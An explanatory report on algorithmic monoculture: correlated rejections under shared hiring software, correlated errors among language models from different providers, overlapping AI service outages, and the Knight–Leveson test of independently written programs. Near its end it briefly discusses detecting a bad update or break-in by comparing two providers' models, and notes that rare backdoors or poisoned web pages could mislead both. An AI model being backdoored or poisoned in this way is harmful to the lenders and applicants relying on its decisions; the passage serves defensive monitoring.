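The comparison has a serious weakness. Kline and colleagues designed their fictional applicants to be equally appealing, so the companies had no consistently strong or weak candidates to agree about. Real applicants differ, and if some are less suited to most of the jobs they apply for, competent employers will often reject the same people even if they screen independently.

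A small group of such people would be enough to produce the pymetrics figures. Suppose 15% of applicants have an 88% chance of rejection at each position and everybody else has a chance of about 34%, which gives the same overall average of 41.8%. Even if the outcomes at each position were then independent, 10% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them, as would 4% of those who applied to ten. The data are therefore consistent with a minority of applicants whom the models repeatedly marked down. The researchers had no measure of how well anybody would have done the jobs, so they could not tell whether those applicants would have been worse at them or whether the games gave an inaccurate measure of their ability.

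People who find a job usually stop looking, so those who apply to ten positions may include an unusually large share of people whom employers keep rejecting. About 84% of people in the data applied only once, so the data can't show whether they would be rejected repeatedly. Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026) in *Q&A* that the paper contains no causal evidence.

The researchers knew what pymetrics recommended but not whom employers interviewed or hired, so they had to infer rejections. They counted "do not recommend" as a rejection because the average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for people to read. That is reasonable, but the result is sensitive to exceptions. If recruiters took a second look at 20% of the applications that the software did not recommend, someone with ten such applications would have an 89% chance of at least one second look. The paper cites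 research on smaller pools in which recruiters shortlisted 18–31% of candidates from the bottom half of a ranking.

The records are also old, and current models may behave differently. Another company acquired pymetrics in August 2022, and its present owner, Harver, did not respond when Lichtenberg asked for comment. Screening based on CVs may produce more or less agreement than screening based on games.

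### Ten applications or 25

Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to score 1,000 randomly chosen people with 495 of its models, to separate the models' behaviour from applicants' choices. This would be impossible with human recruiters, but a model gives the same score every time it receives the same features. None of the 939 people whose results came back failed every model, and the person with the fewest recommendations got 52.

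Nobody applies for 495 different kinds of job, so the researchers limited the models they considered for each person. They kept the models that had scored that person and any model that shared at least one applicant with those. This left an average of 145 models per person, from which they drew random sets of different sizes.

If decisions were independent, ten applications would be enough to bring the average chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. With the real models, it took 25. The simulation is better evidence of correlation than the data on the 522 people who applied to ten positions, because nobody could leave the simulation by finding a job. It still can't show whether the models shared a mistake or a correct judgement.

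The 0.1% is also an average over everyone, and individual chances vary widely. If the person with 52 recommendations applied to 25 positions with models drawn at random from all 495, they would have about a 6% chance of being recommended for none of them. A recommendation only puts an application in front of a recruiter, so most people would need more than 25 applications to get a job.

### Disparities that the average hid

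US regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, to decide which hiring practices deserve scrutiny. A practice has an "adverse impact" if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group and the difference is too large to explain by chance. Across all its positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the rule.

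But pooling positions can conceal large differences. Suppose one model recommends 80% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, while another does the reverse. If both models receive the same number of applicants from each group, the pooled rate is 60% for both groups, even though each model fails the rule badly.

When Bommasani and colleagues tested positions separately, 10.6% of those with enough data had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% had one on Asian applicants. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most-selected group in those positions, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants.

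Among hundreds of positions, some would fail such a test by chance. The researchers corrected for this; without the correction, the figure for Black applicants would be 17.6% of positions. They knew the race of only about 40% of applicants, so they may have missed other cases. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it does not prove illegal discrimination, since an employer may be able to show that the screening is necessary for the job.

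Applicants don't give a name or photograph in the games, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before release. Bana told Smith her guess is that some features act as stand-ins for race. She also noted that the models learn from each client's existing staff, who may not be very diverse. Both explanations could apply even if the employers used different vendors, and the study cannot establish whether 156 separate screening systems would have done better. In the experiment with fictional applicants, about 7% of positions showed discrimination against distinctively Black names, but the two percentages are not directly comparable because they measure different things.

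### How a better ranking can lead to worse hiring

The pymetrics records cannot show whether sharing an algorithm leads employers to hire worse people. Kleinberg and Raghavan address that question in theory, with a model in which two firms take turns in random order to hire one candidate each. A small example shows how both firms can rationally choose the more accurate shared ranking and still end up worse off.

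Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. This example uses one of the ranking methods that Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse, in which a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Each such mistake multiplies the likelihood by 0.5 for a firm's own evaluator and by 0.46 for the shared algorithm. The algorithm therefore puts the best candidate first about 60% of the time, and an evaluator does so about 57% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

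| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the shared algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

In both columns the firm does better with the algorithm, so both firms adopt it. Each then gets 1.236, but would have got 1.241 if neither had adopted it. The loss comes from the second hire, because a shared list that is wrong about the top candidate is often wrong about the next one too.

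In this example the loss is under 0.5%, and it occurs only in a narrow range. If the algorithm put the best candidate first 64% of the time, firms sharing it would average 1.269 each, more than they could get from their own evaluators. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are mostly small too. In one with two firms, sharing reduces the total value of the people hired by about 4%. In another with three firms, each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551.

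The result also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. In one standard model of error, the second name on a shared list is on average exactly as good as a choice from an independent ranking, so sharing does no harm. In another, with 15 candidates and errors that are occasionally very large, the firm that hires second does better with its rival's ranking than with an independent one of equal accuracy. The hiring model is therefore good evidence that more accurate software can fail to improve hiring overall, but weak evidence that sharing does much damage in normal operation.

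Employers would not easily notice such a loss, because each firm sees that the algorithm outperforms its own evaluator but doesn't see the better candidates that every firm missed.

### With a fixed number of jobs, sharing changes who misses out

Hedden and Raghavan dispute that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without a job however the employers choose. When the employers share a ranking, those ten are the people at the bottom. When each employer has its own ranking, even a candidate whom all 90 rank second could miss out, if each employer has a different first choice and hires that person.

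The paper illustrates this with three candidates and two firms. A shared algorithm can rank the three in six ways, and a given candidate is left without a job in two of them. Two separate algorithms can produce 36 pairs of rankings, and the same candidate is left without a job in 12. If every ranking is equally likely, the candidate's chance of being left without a job is one in three either way.

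The same reasoning applies to groups. If all rankings are random, a shared algorithm is no more likely than separate ones to exclude every member of a group. If every available algorithm ranks some group last, sharing is worse, because separate algorithms would rank different groups last. But if no algorithm is that extreme, a shared algorithm can't exclude an entire group, while separate ones still could by chance. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that none of these situations is obviously the most realistic.

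The pymetrics study doesn't refute this strong reply to the claim that sharing causes unemployment. The 0.5 cut-off determined which applicants went forward, not how many people employers hired. With 2,404 applications and a typical pass rate of 58%, about 1,400 people would still be competing for the job.

Hedden and Raghavan's argument is less reassuring for the applicants who score lowest. They assume that employers work down a complete ranking, so the runner-up at one firm may be the first choice at the next. An applicant below a fixed cut-off doesn't get that benefit as long as plenty of others pass. They also argue that any decent algorithm will respond when people gain qualifications or do well at work, so the same people need not miss out every year. But in the pymetrics system, an applicant's game results stayed fixed for 330 days, which is long enough for someone to use up their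 savings.

### Loans and other cases without a fixed number of places

The argument fails when the number of successful applicants can change. Hedden and Raghavan accept this for a hypothetical labour market in which every firm hires anyone above a fixed score, because separate algorithms would then create more jobs. They also note a smaller exception, in which firms that share a ranking may pursue the same few candidates, so some positions may go unfilled.

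Lending can come close to the fixed-score case if each lender approves anyone whose score passes a cut-off. A lender can often fund an additional good loan by borrowing more money or selling existing loans to a buyer such as Fannie Mae, so it need not refuse one applicant to approve another. If one lender wrongly refuses a good borrower, the borrower can still get a loan from another lender, unless both use the same algorithm.

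Hedden and Raghavan treat lending as similar to hiring "to a first approximation", because lenders have a certain amount of money to lend. That is a fair description of a small lender short of funds, or of any lender during a credit crisis. For large lenders in ordinary times, the fixed-score description seems closer, and a fault they share can reduce the total number of loans as well as change who gets them.

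Separate algorithms have a disadvantage here too, because a second opinion helps people who will not repay as well as people who will. If each lender wrongly approves 10% of the people who will not repay, such a person has a 19% chance of approval from at least one of two independent lenders, but only a 10% chance if the lenders share an algorithm.

Decisions about entitlement can differ even more from the hiring model. A public body that pays a disability benefit to everyone who qualifies has no fixed number of places, so an algorithm that wrongly refuses 5% of claimants leaves those people without the money. If several public bodies use the same algorithm to decide different benefits, the same people may be wrongly refused all of them.

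### One scoring rule to game

A shared scoring rule gives dishonest applicants a single target. Hedden and Raghavan describe a model in which an applicant can either become a better candidate or learn to game a test. Real improvement raises the applicant's score on every employer's test a little, while gaming one test raises that score a lot and leaves the others unchanged. Gaming a test therefore becomes more valuable as more employers rely on it.

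Suppose a trick raises an applicant's chance of a recommendation from 58% to 90%. Someone who applies to ten employers gains 0.32 recommendations on average if the trick works at only one of them, but 3.2 for the same effort if all ten use the same rule. Selling the trick also becomes more profitable.

Hedden and Raghavan point out that even if employers used separate rules, an applicant might still prefer to game the rules of one favourite employer rather than improve a little everywhere. Averaging several different algorithms into one score would make any single trick less useful.

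The pymetrics system falls between these cases. Each client's model learned from different employees, so a style of play that scored well with a bank's model might have scored poorly with a warehouse's. But every model used the same stored results, so an applicant who had someone else play the games could have reused that person's performance for 330 days. An intruder who stole the models could have calculated which style of play would succeed with the most employers and sold the answer.

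When the number of jobs is fixed, each applicant who succeeds this way takes a job from an honest one. Employers suffer too, because the score no longer predicts job performance well. No single employer has an obvious reason to suspect the problem.

The provider can notice cheating more easily than any one employer can. If three applicants at each of 100 employers play in the same suspicious way, each employer sees only three odd results, while the provider sees all 300. The provider can then change the rule for every client at once. It would also have to cancel the stored results of people who had already cheated, who would otherwise keep benefiting until those results expired.

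### One provider to audit

Hedden and Raghavan argue that a shared algorithm makes discrimination easier to detect and correct, because every outcome can be traced to one ranking. The pymetrics study partly supports this argument, since one agreement with the vendor gave researchers data from 156 employers, and the vendor could rerun old applications through its models. A provider that found a fault could likewise rerun applications through a corrected model and list everyone it would have recommended, whereas recruiters can't reliably repeat a judgement they made two years ago.

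But employers that share a provider also share its audit, including any mistakes in it. Pymetrics had checked its recommendations and published a result showing no problem, which was accurate for all positions pooled together. Bana told Smith that buyers tend to accept an audit's findings without question. An employer that relied on the pooled figures might not have known if one of its positions failed the four-fifths rule.

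Public rules can lead others to make the same mistake. New York City requires employers to have hiring algorithms audited for bias, and Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's worked example appears to merge data from different positions and employers. They recommend testing each position separately. But many positions have too few applicants for a reliable test, and the study left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

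Employers can also check the algorithm without the vendor's help. Bana recommends letting a random sample of applicants through the first stage, whatever their scores, and seeing how they do. For a typical pymetrics position, about 1,000 applicants would fall below the cut-off, so a 2% sample of them would add about 20 people for recruiters to assess. If those 20 did as well in interviews as the people the software recommended, the employer would have good reason to question the scores.

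Such a sample could reveal several of the problems in this section, including a rule that applicants had learned to game and a model that somebody had tampered with. It would also help applicants at the bottom of every list. If ten employers each let through a random 2%, an applicant the software rejected at all ten would have an 18% chance of reaching at least one recruiter.

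## Whether AI models from different providers fail independently

AI models from competing companies share many of their mistakes, and the companies may depend on the same suppliers. This can limit the benefit of adding a second provider, as organisations that depend on one are often advised to do. A second provider can keep work going while the first is down, and it can expose mistakes if its model is right where the first is wrong.

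### Models often choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models. Some of their data came from Helm, a Stanford University leaderboard where 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A second leaderboard, from Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

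When two models both answered a question on Helm incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. On Hugging Face, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

The more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even if they came from different companies. In the paper's regression for Helm, two models from different companies pick the same wrong option about 60% of the time if both have average accuracy, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation better than average. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 percentage points. The models a bank or hospital would most want to buy therefore tend to make the most similar mistakes. Faulty answer keys could explain part of this, since two good models that both correctly answer a wrongly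 marked question would appear to share an error.

Two providers may offer the same model under different brand names. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, picked the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

The 60% figure measures how often two models' answers match when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. If two models each get 20% of questions wrong, independently of each other, both are wrong on 4% of questions. They give the same wrong answer on 2.4% if their errors match 60% of the time, and on 1.3% if they match only by chance. A yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan, has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree. A lender therefore needs to know how often the second model is wrong when the first one is.

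Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by using language models to rank real CVs. In one simulation, up to 20 employers with the same job description each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, 75% of applicants would get no interview if every employer used the same ranking, and 0.3% would get none if the rankings were random and independent. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Using several models therefore helped a great deal, but less than independent rankings would have. As with the pymetrics records, some of the gap between 20% and 0.3% may reflect models correctly rejecting the same applicants.

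### Correlated forecasts from three companies

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 already settled yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Newer versions have since replaced these models. Each model gave a probability that the answer was yes, and its error was that probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no).

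The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall in exact proportion. Excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single forecaster with some random variation, and cites earlier research that found a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

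These correlations are much weaker evidence of shared mistakes than they look, because every forecaster's error on a question is measured against the same outcome. Suppose two people each write down a random number between 0 and 1 for every question, and half the answers are yes. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the guesses a variance of about 0.083, so the correlation between the two people's errors is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083), or 0.75. The models' average correlation was 0.77. The models' errors may well be related, but this measure can't separate shared mistakes from events that nobody could foresee. The comparison with human forecasters is fair only if the earlier research calculated errors in the same way.

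The direction of the errors is better evidence of a common bias. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would still give a result about 11 points too high.

### How many independent models a group is worth

The effective number of independent models is how many truly independent models would give the same benefit as a given set of correlated ones. For N models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is:

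effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from averaging the models' errors. If each error has variance σ² and the errors are independent, the variance of their average is σ²/N. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance is σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. The effective number is how many independent models would give the same variance. As N grows, it approaches 1/ρ, and adding more models cannot raise it above that limit.

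| Average error correlation | 2 models | 10 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.40 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.68 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether errors were independent among ten AI agents that bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The agents' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the effective number of independent forecasters was about 1.4. Raising the number of agents from five to 40 hardly changed the effective number, as the formula for it predicts. The market picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent working alone (70.2%).

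All ten agents ran the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, so the result shows how little extra copies of one model add and is not direct evidence about ten providers. In separate runs, the researchers compared four small models from different developers, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The average error correlation was 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between runs of different models. At a correlation of 0.40, ten models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. That is a real gain, but the large commercial models that most organisations use could be more alike in their errors if Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy carries over.

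Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the kind of answer that people or other models rated more highly. In one family of models, this training raised the error correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters, and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. Developers commonly use such training, so it could also make competing models more similar, but the experiment measured only copies of the same model.

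Telling ten copies of Llama to play different roles, such as a sceptic or a subject expert, also reduced the correlation and was much simpler than adding a second model. It raised their effective number from 1.6 to about 2, almost as high as for a mixture of two developers' models, without reducing accuracy.

However, a high effective number isn't always good. Making a model's choices more random raised the number to 3.4 but cut accuracy from about 70% to 62%. The errors were less alike because more of them were random.

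### The dispute over the baseline

Any claim that models agree too much depends on how much agreement to expect from independent models. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that earlier studies set this baseline too low because they ignored how hard each question is. Garg also co-wrote the leaderboard study, so he is partly criticizing his own work.

Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and two models each get 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones wrong. Each model's overall error rate is 20%, so multiplying the two rates gives a baseline of 4% of questions that both get wrong. But even if their errors are independent within each half, both will be wrong on 6.25% of questions, and the extra joint failures all come from the hard half.

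Jo and colleagues reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each answer option an easiness d, and then assumes that the models respond independently:

probability of a correct response = Φ(aθ + d)

Here *a* is how sharply an option separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. After this adjustment for difficulty, the excess agreement was much smaller, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

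Their second experiment shows why this is inconclusive. Researchers can tell which questions are hard only from which ones models get wrong. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared almost independent, because the calculation treated any mistake they all made as evidence that the question was hard. When the researchers added other companies' models to the comparison, the excess agreement reappeared. A blind spot shared by every model in a study would therefore look like question difficulty. The paper also proves that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of agreement without assuming that the models influence each other or share a cause.

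Jo and colleagues found two clusters of models in the Hugging Face data. The clusters matched developers and model families better than they matched strengths in particular subjects, and Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some real monoculture. They could not tell whether the same was true on Helm.

If two models wrongly reject the same 200 applicants, the second model has not protected those applicants, whatever the cause. The cause is disputed, and it matters to a deployer because it affects the remedy. If the models learned the same mistake from similar training, a differently trained model might avoid it. If the cases are simply hard, a third provider's model would probably fail on them too, just as some inputs can defeat every version of a program written by separate teams. The deployer would then do better to collect more information about those cases or have a person decide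 them.

### Predicting which models will fail together

A deployer choosing a second provider would like to know in advance which models make different mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for clues in ordinary writing. They gave 38 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6, 100 open-ended prompts and collected about 50 answers to each from every model. They then used file compression to measure how different two models' answers were:

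distance = (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / (the larger of C(x) and C(y))

C(x) and C(y) are the compressed sizes of two answers, and C(xy) is the compressed size of both joined together. If two answers compress to 100 bytes each and 120 bytes together, they share many patterns and the distance is 0.2. If they compress to 190 bytes together, the distance is 0.9. The researchers also repeated the calculation after scrambling the order of the bytes in each answer, to remove differences due only to how often each byte occurred.

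Pairs of models whose writing differed more tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. After adjusting for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning, the average rank correlation was −0.216, where −1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 would mean no predictive value. Squaring it suggests that differences in writing explain only about 5% of the remaining variation in how pairs rank. The correlation was negative on all ten tests, but on six of them the margin of error included zero.

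The difference between the extremes was larger. Tieman and Markou scored shared failure on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The average was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for those with the most different. Grouping pairs by the meaning of their answers gave nearly equal averages (0.141 and 0.139), so models that express different ideas in conversation can still be wrong about the same things.

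This could help a deployer shortlist providers without access to their models' internals. It is too weak to replace testing the models directly on cases with known answers, and Tieman and Markou did not test whether combining the most distant models would reduce errors.

### AI services are having more bad days

Outages at AI services are common enough to make a backup worth considering. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) describes a count by Ookla, an internet-testing company, of major disruption days at ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. The total for the four services rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. A day on which two services had major disruptions counts twice.

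Ookla used reports from Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services. It counted a day as a major disruption if a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports over the whole period, January 2025 to mid-April 2026. This is a poor way to compare years for a service that is gaining users. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025, which pulled down its median, and then accounted for 39 of the 51 disruption days in 2026. The other three services together had 12, up from at most six a year earlier. The rise in disruption is probably real, but much smaller than the headline increase.

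Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) cites Anthropic's own figures, which show that the service other companies' software uses to reach Claude was available about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April. That left about 20 hours of disruption.

### The morning three services failed together

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all had outages at once. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that single outages are common but that all three failing together is unusual. Claude and Grok began failing within minutes of each other, shortly after 9:25 a.m. Eastern time. OpenAI reported problems from 10:43.

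Ticong calculated from the companies' timelines that all three services were affected for 93 minutes (*ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, 2026), which matches the time from the start of OpenAI's fault to the end of Claude's. But OpenAI put a fix in place after about 34 minutes and later recorded a second period of errors, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). The three services may therefore have been down together for less than 93 minutes. OpenAI's fault also affected only some users.

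No company has confirmed that the Claude and Grok outages had a common cause. SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to unnamed "impacted compute partners" (Engadget, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*, 2026). Anthropic may well be one of them, because in May it had agreed to run Claude on Colossus 1, a SpaceX supercomputer near Memphis (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic to use SpaceX’s Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference*, 2026). Anthropic attributed its own outage only to an infrastructure issue. A common cause is plausible, given the contract and the timing.

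The case for including ChatGPT is weaker. OpenAI blamed a routing error, and ChatGPT's problems began more than an hour after the others'. Some users suggested, according to ITPro, that people switched from Claude and Grok to ChatGPT and overloaded it. Nobody has shown that this happened, but such overload is a weakness of backup plans, because a provider with enough capacity for its own customers may not have enough for its rivals' customers too.

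The overlap could also be a coincidence. If each service were down 0.95% of the time, as Claude was in the spring, and the outages were independent and equally likely at any hour, all three would be down together for about 27 seconds a year. At that rate, 34 minutes of overlap would take about 75 years to accumulate. But faults may be more frequent when demand is high and engineers are making changes. If the same downtime fell only within a 40-hour working week, 34 minutes of overlap would take about four years, so a coincidence would not be very surprising.

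On 18 November 2025, a single fault at Cloudflare, whose network delivers about 20% of the world's websites, interrupted ChatGPT and reportedly Claude. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) puts the downtime at about five and a half hours. A deployer with contracts for both services could have lost both because of this fault.

### What a second provider buys during an outage

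A service that is available 99.05% of the time is down for about 83 hours a year. If a second service is equally reliable, fails independently and can take over at once, both will be down together for only about 47 minutes a year. If the second is also down during a tenth of the first one's downtime, their shared downtime rises to more than eight hours. That is still a tenfold improvement over one service, but common causes account for most of the shared downtime. A deployer should therefore ask both providers which data centres and network companies they depend on, and whether either can switch to others.

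To check that the backup will work in an outage, Ticong recommends temporarily removing the main model from a workflow and seeing whether staff can complete the same task without requesting access, rebuilding instructions or waiting for engineers. In a decision tool, the second model may also score the same person differently. An employer that switches models halfway through ranking applicants should therefore rescore everyone with the new one, or the results will depend partly on who applied before the outage.

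### What a second provider buys against wrong answers

To use a second provider to catch mistakes, a deployer has to send the same case to both models and have a person examine the disagreements. Keeping the second provider on standby does not catch them. If each model is wrong with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both are wrong is p² + ρp(1 − p).

The table applies this to 10,000 yes-or-no loan decisions. Each model is wrong on 5% of them, so one model alone would make 500 mistakes. The table assumes that the person always resolves a disagreement correctly.

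| Error correlation | Mistakes both models make | Disagreements to review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 950 |
| 0.40 | 215 | 570 |
| 0.68 | 348 | 304 |
| 1 | 500 | 0 |

Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between small models from different developers. At that level, the second provider's model would expose more than half of the first one's mistakes. It would miss the other 215, and staff might be too confident in those decisions because the models agreed.

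A less accurate second model can catch more of the first model's mistakes if the two models' errors are less correlated. Suppose a lender can choose between a second model that is wrong 5% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.68, and one that is wrong 8% of the time, with a correlation of 0.40. Choosing the less accurate model would reduce shared mistakes from 348 to about 277 but increase disagreements from 304 to about 750. The lender would have to decide whether catching 71 more mistakes is worth some 440 extra reviews.

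A related problem arises when one model judges another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that the judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. A deployer that uses a second provider's model to check the first's answers should first test it on cases with known answers to see how many errors it misses.

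A second provider is more useful against faults that begin inside the first, such as a bad update or a break-in, because those faults should not affect the other provider's model. The deployer can check for them by running a daily sample of cases through both models, without paying to run every case twice. Suppose the two models normally disagree on 5.7% of decisions, as they would at a correlation of 0.40, and an update wrongly reverses 12% of the first model's decisions. In a sample of 100 cases, the expected number of disagreements would rise from about 6 to about 16. A lender making this comparison would probably notice within a day or two, even if neither provider had reported a problem.

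Such a sample would probably miss a rare backdoor, and a poisoned web page that both providers had used could mislead both models. The deployer also has to measure the correlation on its own decisions, since figures from exam questions may not apply to loans. It can run both models on old cases and count how often both were wrong. A lender can do this mostly for loans it approved, because it seldom learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

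## The Knight–Leveson test of independently written programs

Software engineers faced the problem of shared mistakes decades before language models. In the 1970s, researchers proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program without consulting each other. All the versions receive the same input, and a small program called a voter picks the majority's answer. With three versions, one can be wrong without affecting the result.

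The method works best if the versions fail independently. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate, suggested that combining versions might even save money, because each would need less testing. By the mid-1980s, engineers had put pairs of programs into the wing-flap controls of the Airbus A310 and into railway signalling around Gothenburg, where the signals turned red if the two programs disagreed.

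John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, doubted that separately written programs would fail independently. They tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

### 27 programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson asked students in advanced computer science classes to write a program for a simple anti-missile system. Nine students at Virginia and 18 at Irvine each wrote a version and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Most had less than a year's programming experience outside their degrees.

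The program received up to 100 points representing radar echoes. It checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fitted inside a circle of a given size, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. It had to report this decision and its intermediate results, 241 values in all. The researchers counted a failure if a program crashed or any of these values differed from those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

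Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers gave every version a different set, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran the 27 versions on one million random inputs, which they estimated to equal about 20 years of real use.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such inputs. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

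Shared teaching does not explain the result, because versions from different universities also failed together. One version from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together 325 times. Given their individual failure rates, about two joint failures would be expected if their failures were independent.

### Different mistakes, same input

Some of the students made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They measured the angle at one of the points and remembered that an angle of zero means a straight line, but forgot that 180 degrees does too. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another fail 37 times, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

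But a shared mistake did not always lead to shared failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong answers when a computer rounds the numbers. This mistake made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times.

Many joint failures came from mistakes that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs, but the same kind of input exposed them. A deployer who checks that two vendors' code is different therefore still can't conclude that their products will fail separately.

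The experiment also left out errors in the specification, which in ordinary projects can cause all the versions to fail together. Knight and Leveson used a specification that other researchers had already tried out and whose ambiguities had been corrected.

### The advocates' objections

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment repeatedly over the next few years. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their objections one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The reply is partisan, but most of its answers are based on published figures.

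The critics blamed the joint failures on a casual programming process, classroom programmers and too little testing. Knight and Leveson replied that their versions failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in one of the UCLA experiments, but conceded that the inputs in that experiment may have been unusually hard. Experience did not prevent shared failures either. One Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience wrote a version whose failures correlated with those of a version written by a Virginia student who had none.

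Avizienis and Lyu also cited a later UCLA experiment, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them. But counting identical faults does not measure how often programs fail together, as the cosine example shows, and Knight and Leveson found no sign that the UCLA researchers had tested for independence. They added that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

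The most convincing answer was a replication by a NASA-led group, which collected 20 programs from four universities, using methods close to those at UCLA, and ran them on 921,000 inputs. The group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Knight and Kelly were both co-authors on the resulting paper (Eckhardt, Caglayan et al., 1991).

Joseph objected to Knight and Leveson's definition of failure, which counted a three-version system as failing whenever two versions failed, even if their wrong answers differed and the voter could have noticed. Knight and Leveson replied that if giving no answer counted as success, a program could become perfectly reliable by always stopping. That is a good reply for an aircraft in flight, but the objection is harder to dismiss for decision tools, because a lender can pass a disagreement to a person and decide the next day. Such a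 review doesn't help with yes-or-no decisions, where two models that are both wrong always give the same answer.

Long afterwards, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the correlation of faults a debatable topic.

### Useful without being independent

Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, used the 1986 data to show why many people have been wrong to take the 1986 result as proof that extra versions are useless. They paired each Virginia version with each Irvine version and calculated how often both failed.

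| | Average failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One version | 702 |
| Both versions in a pair | 11 |
| Both versions, if independent | 0.4 |

A pair of versions was 64 times more reliable than a single version, but 30 times less reliable than it would have been if the versions had failed independently. Popov and colleagues warn against assuming that either ratio would hold in another project. Making each version 100 times more reliable would make a pair 100 times more reliable if the first ratio stayed constant, but 10,000 times more reliable if the second did.

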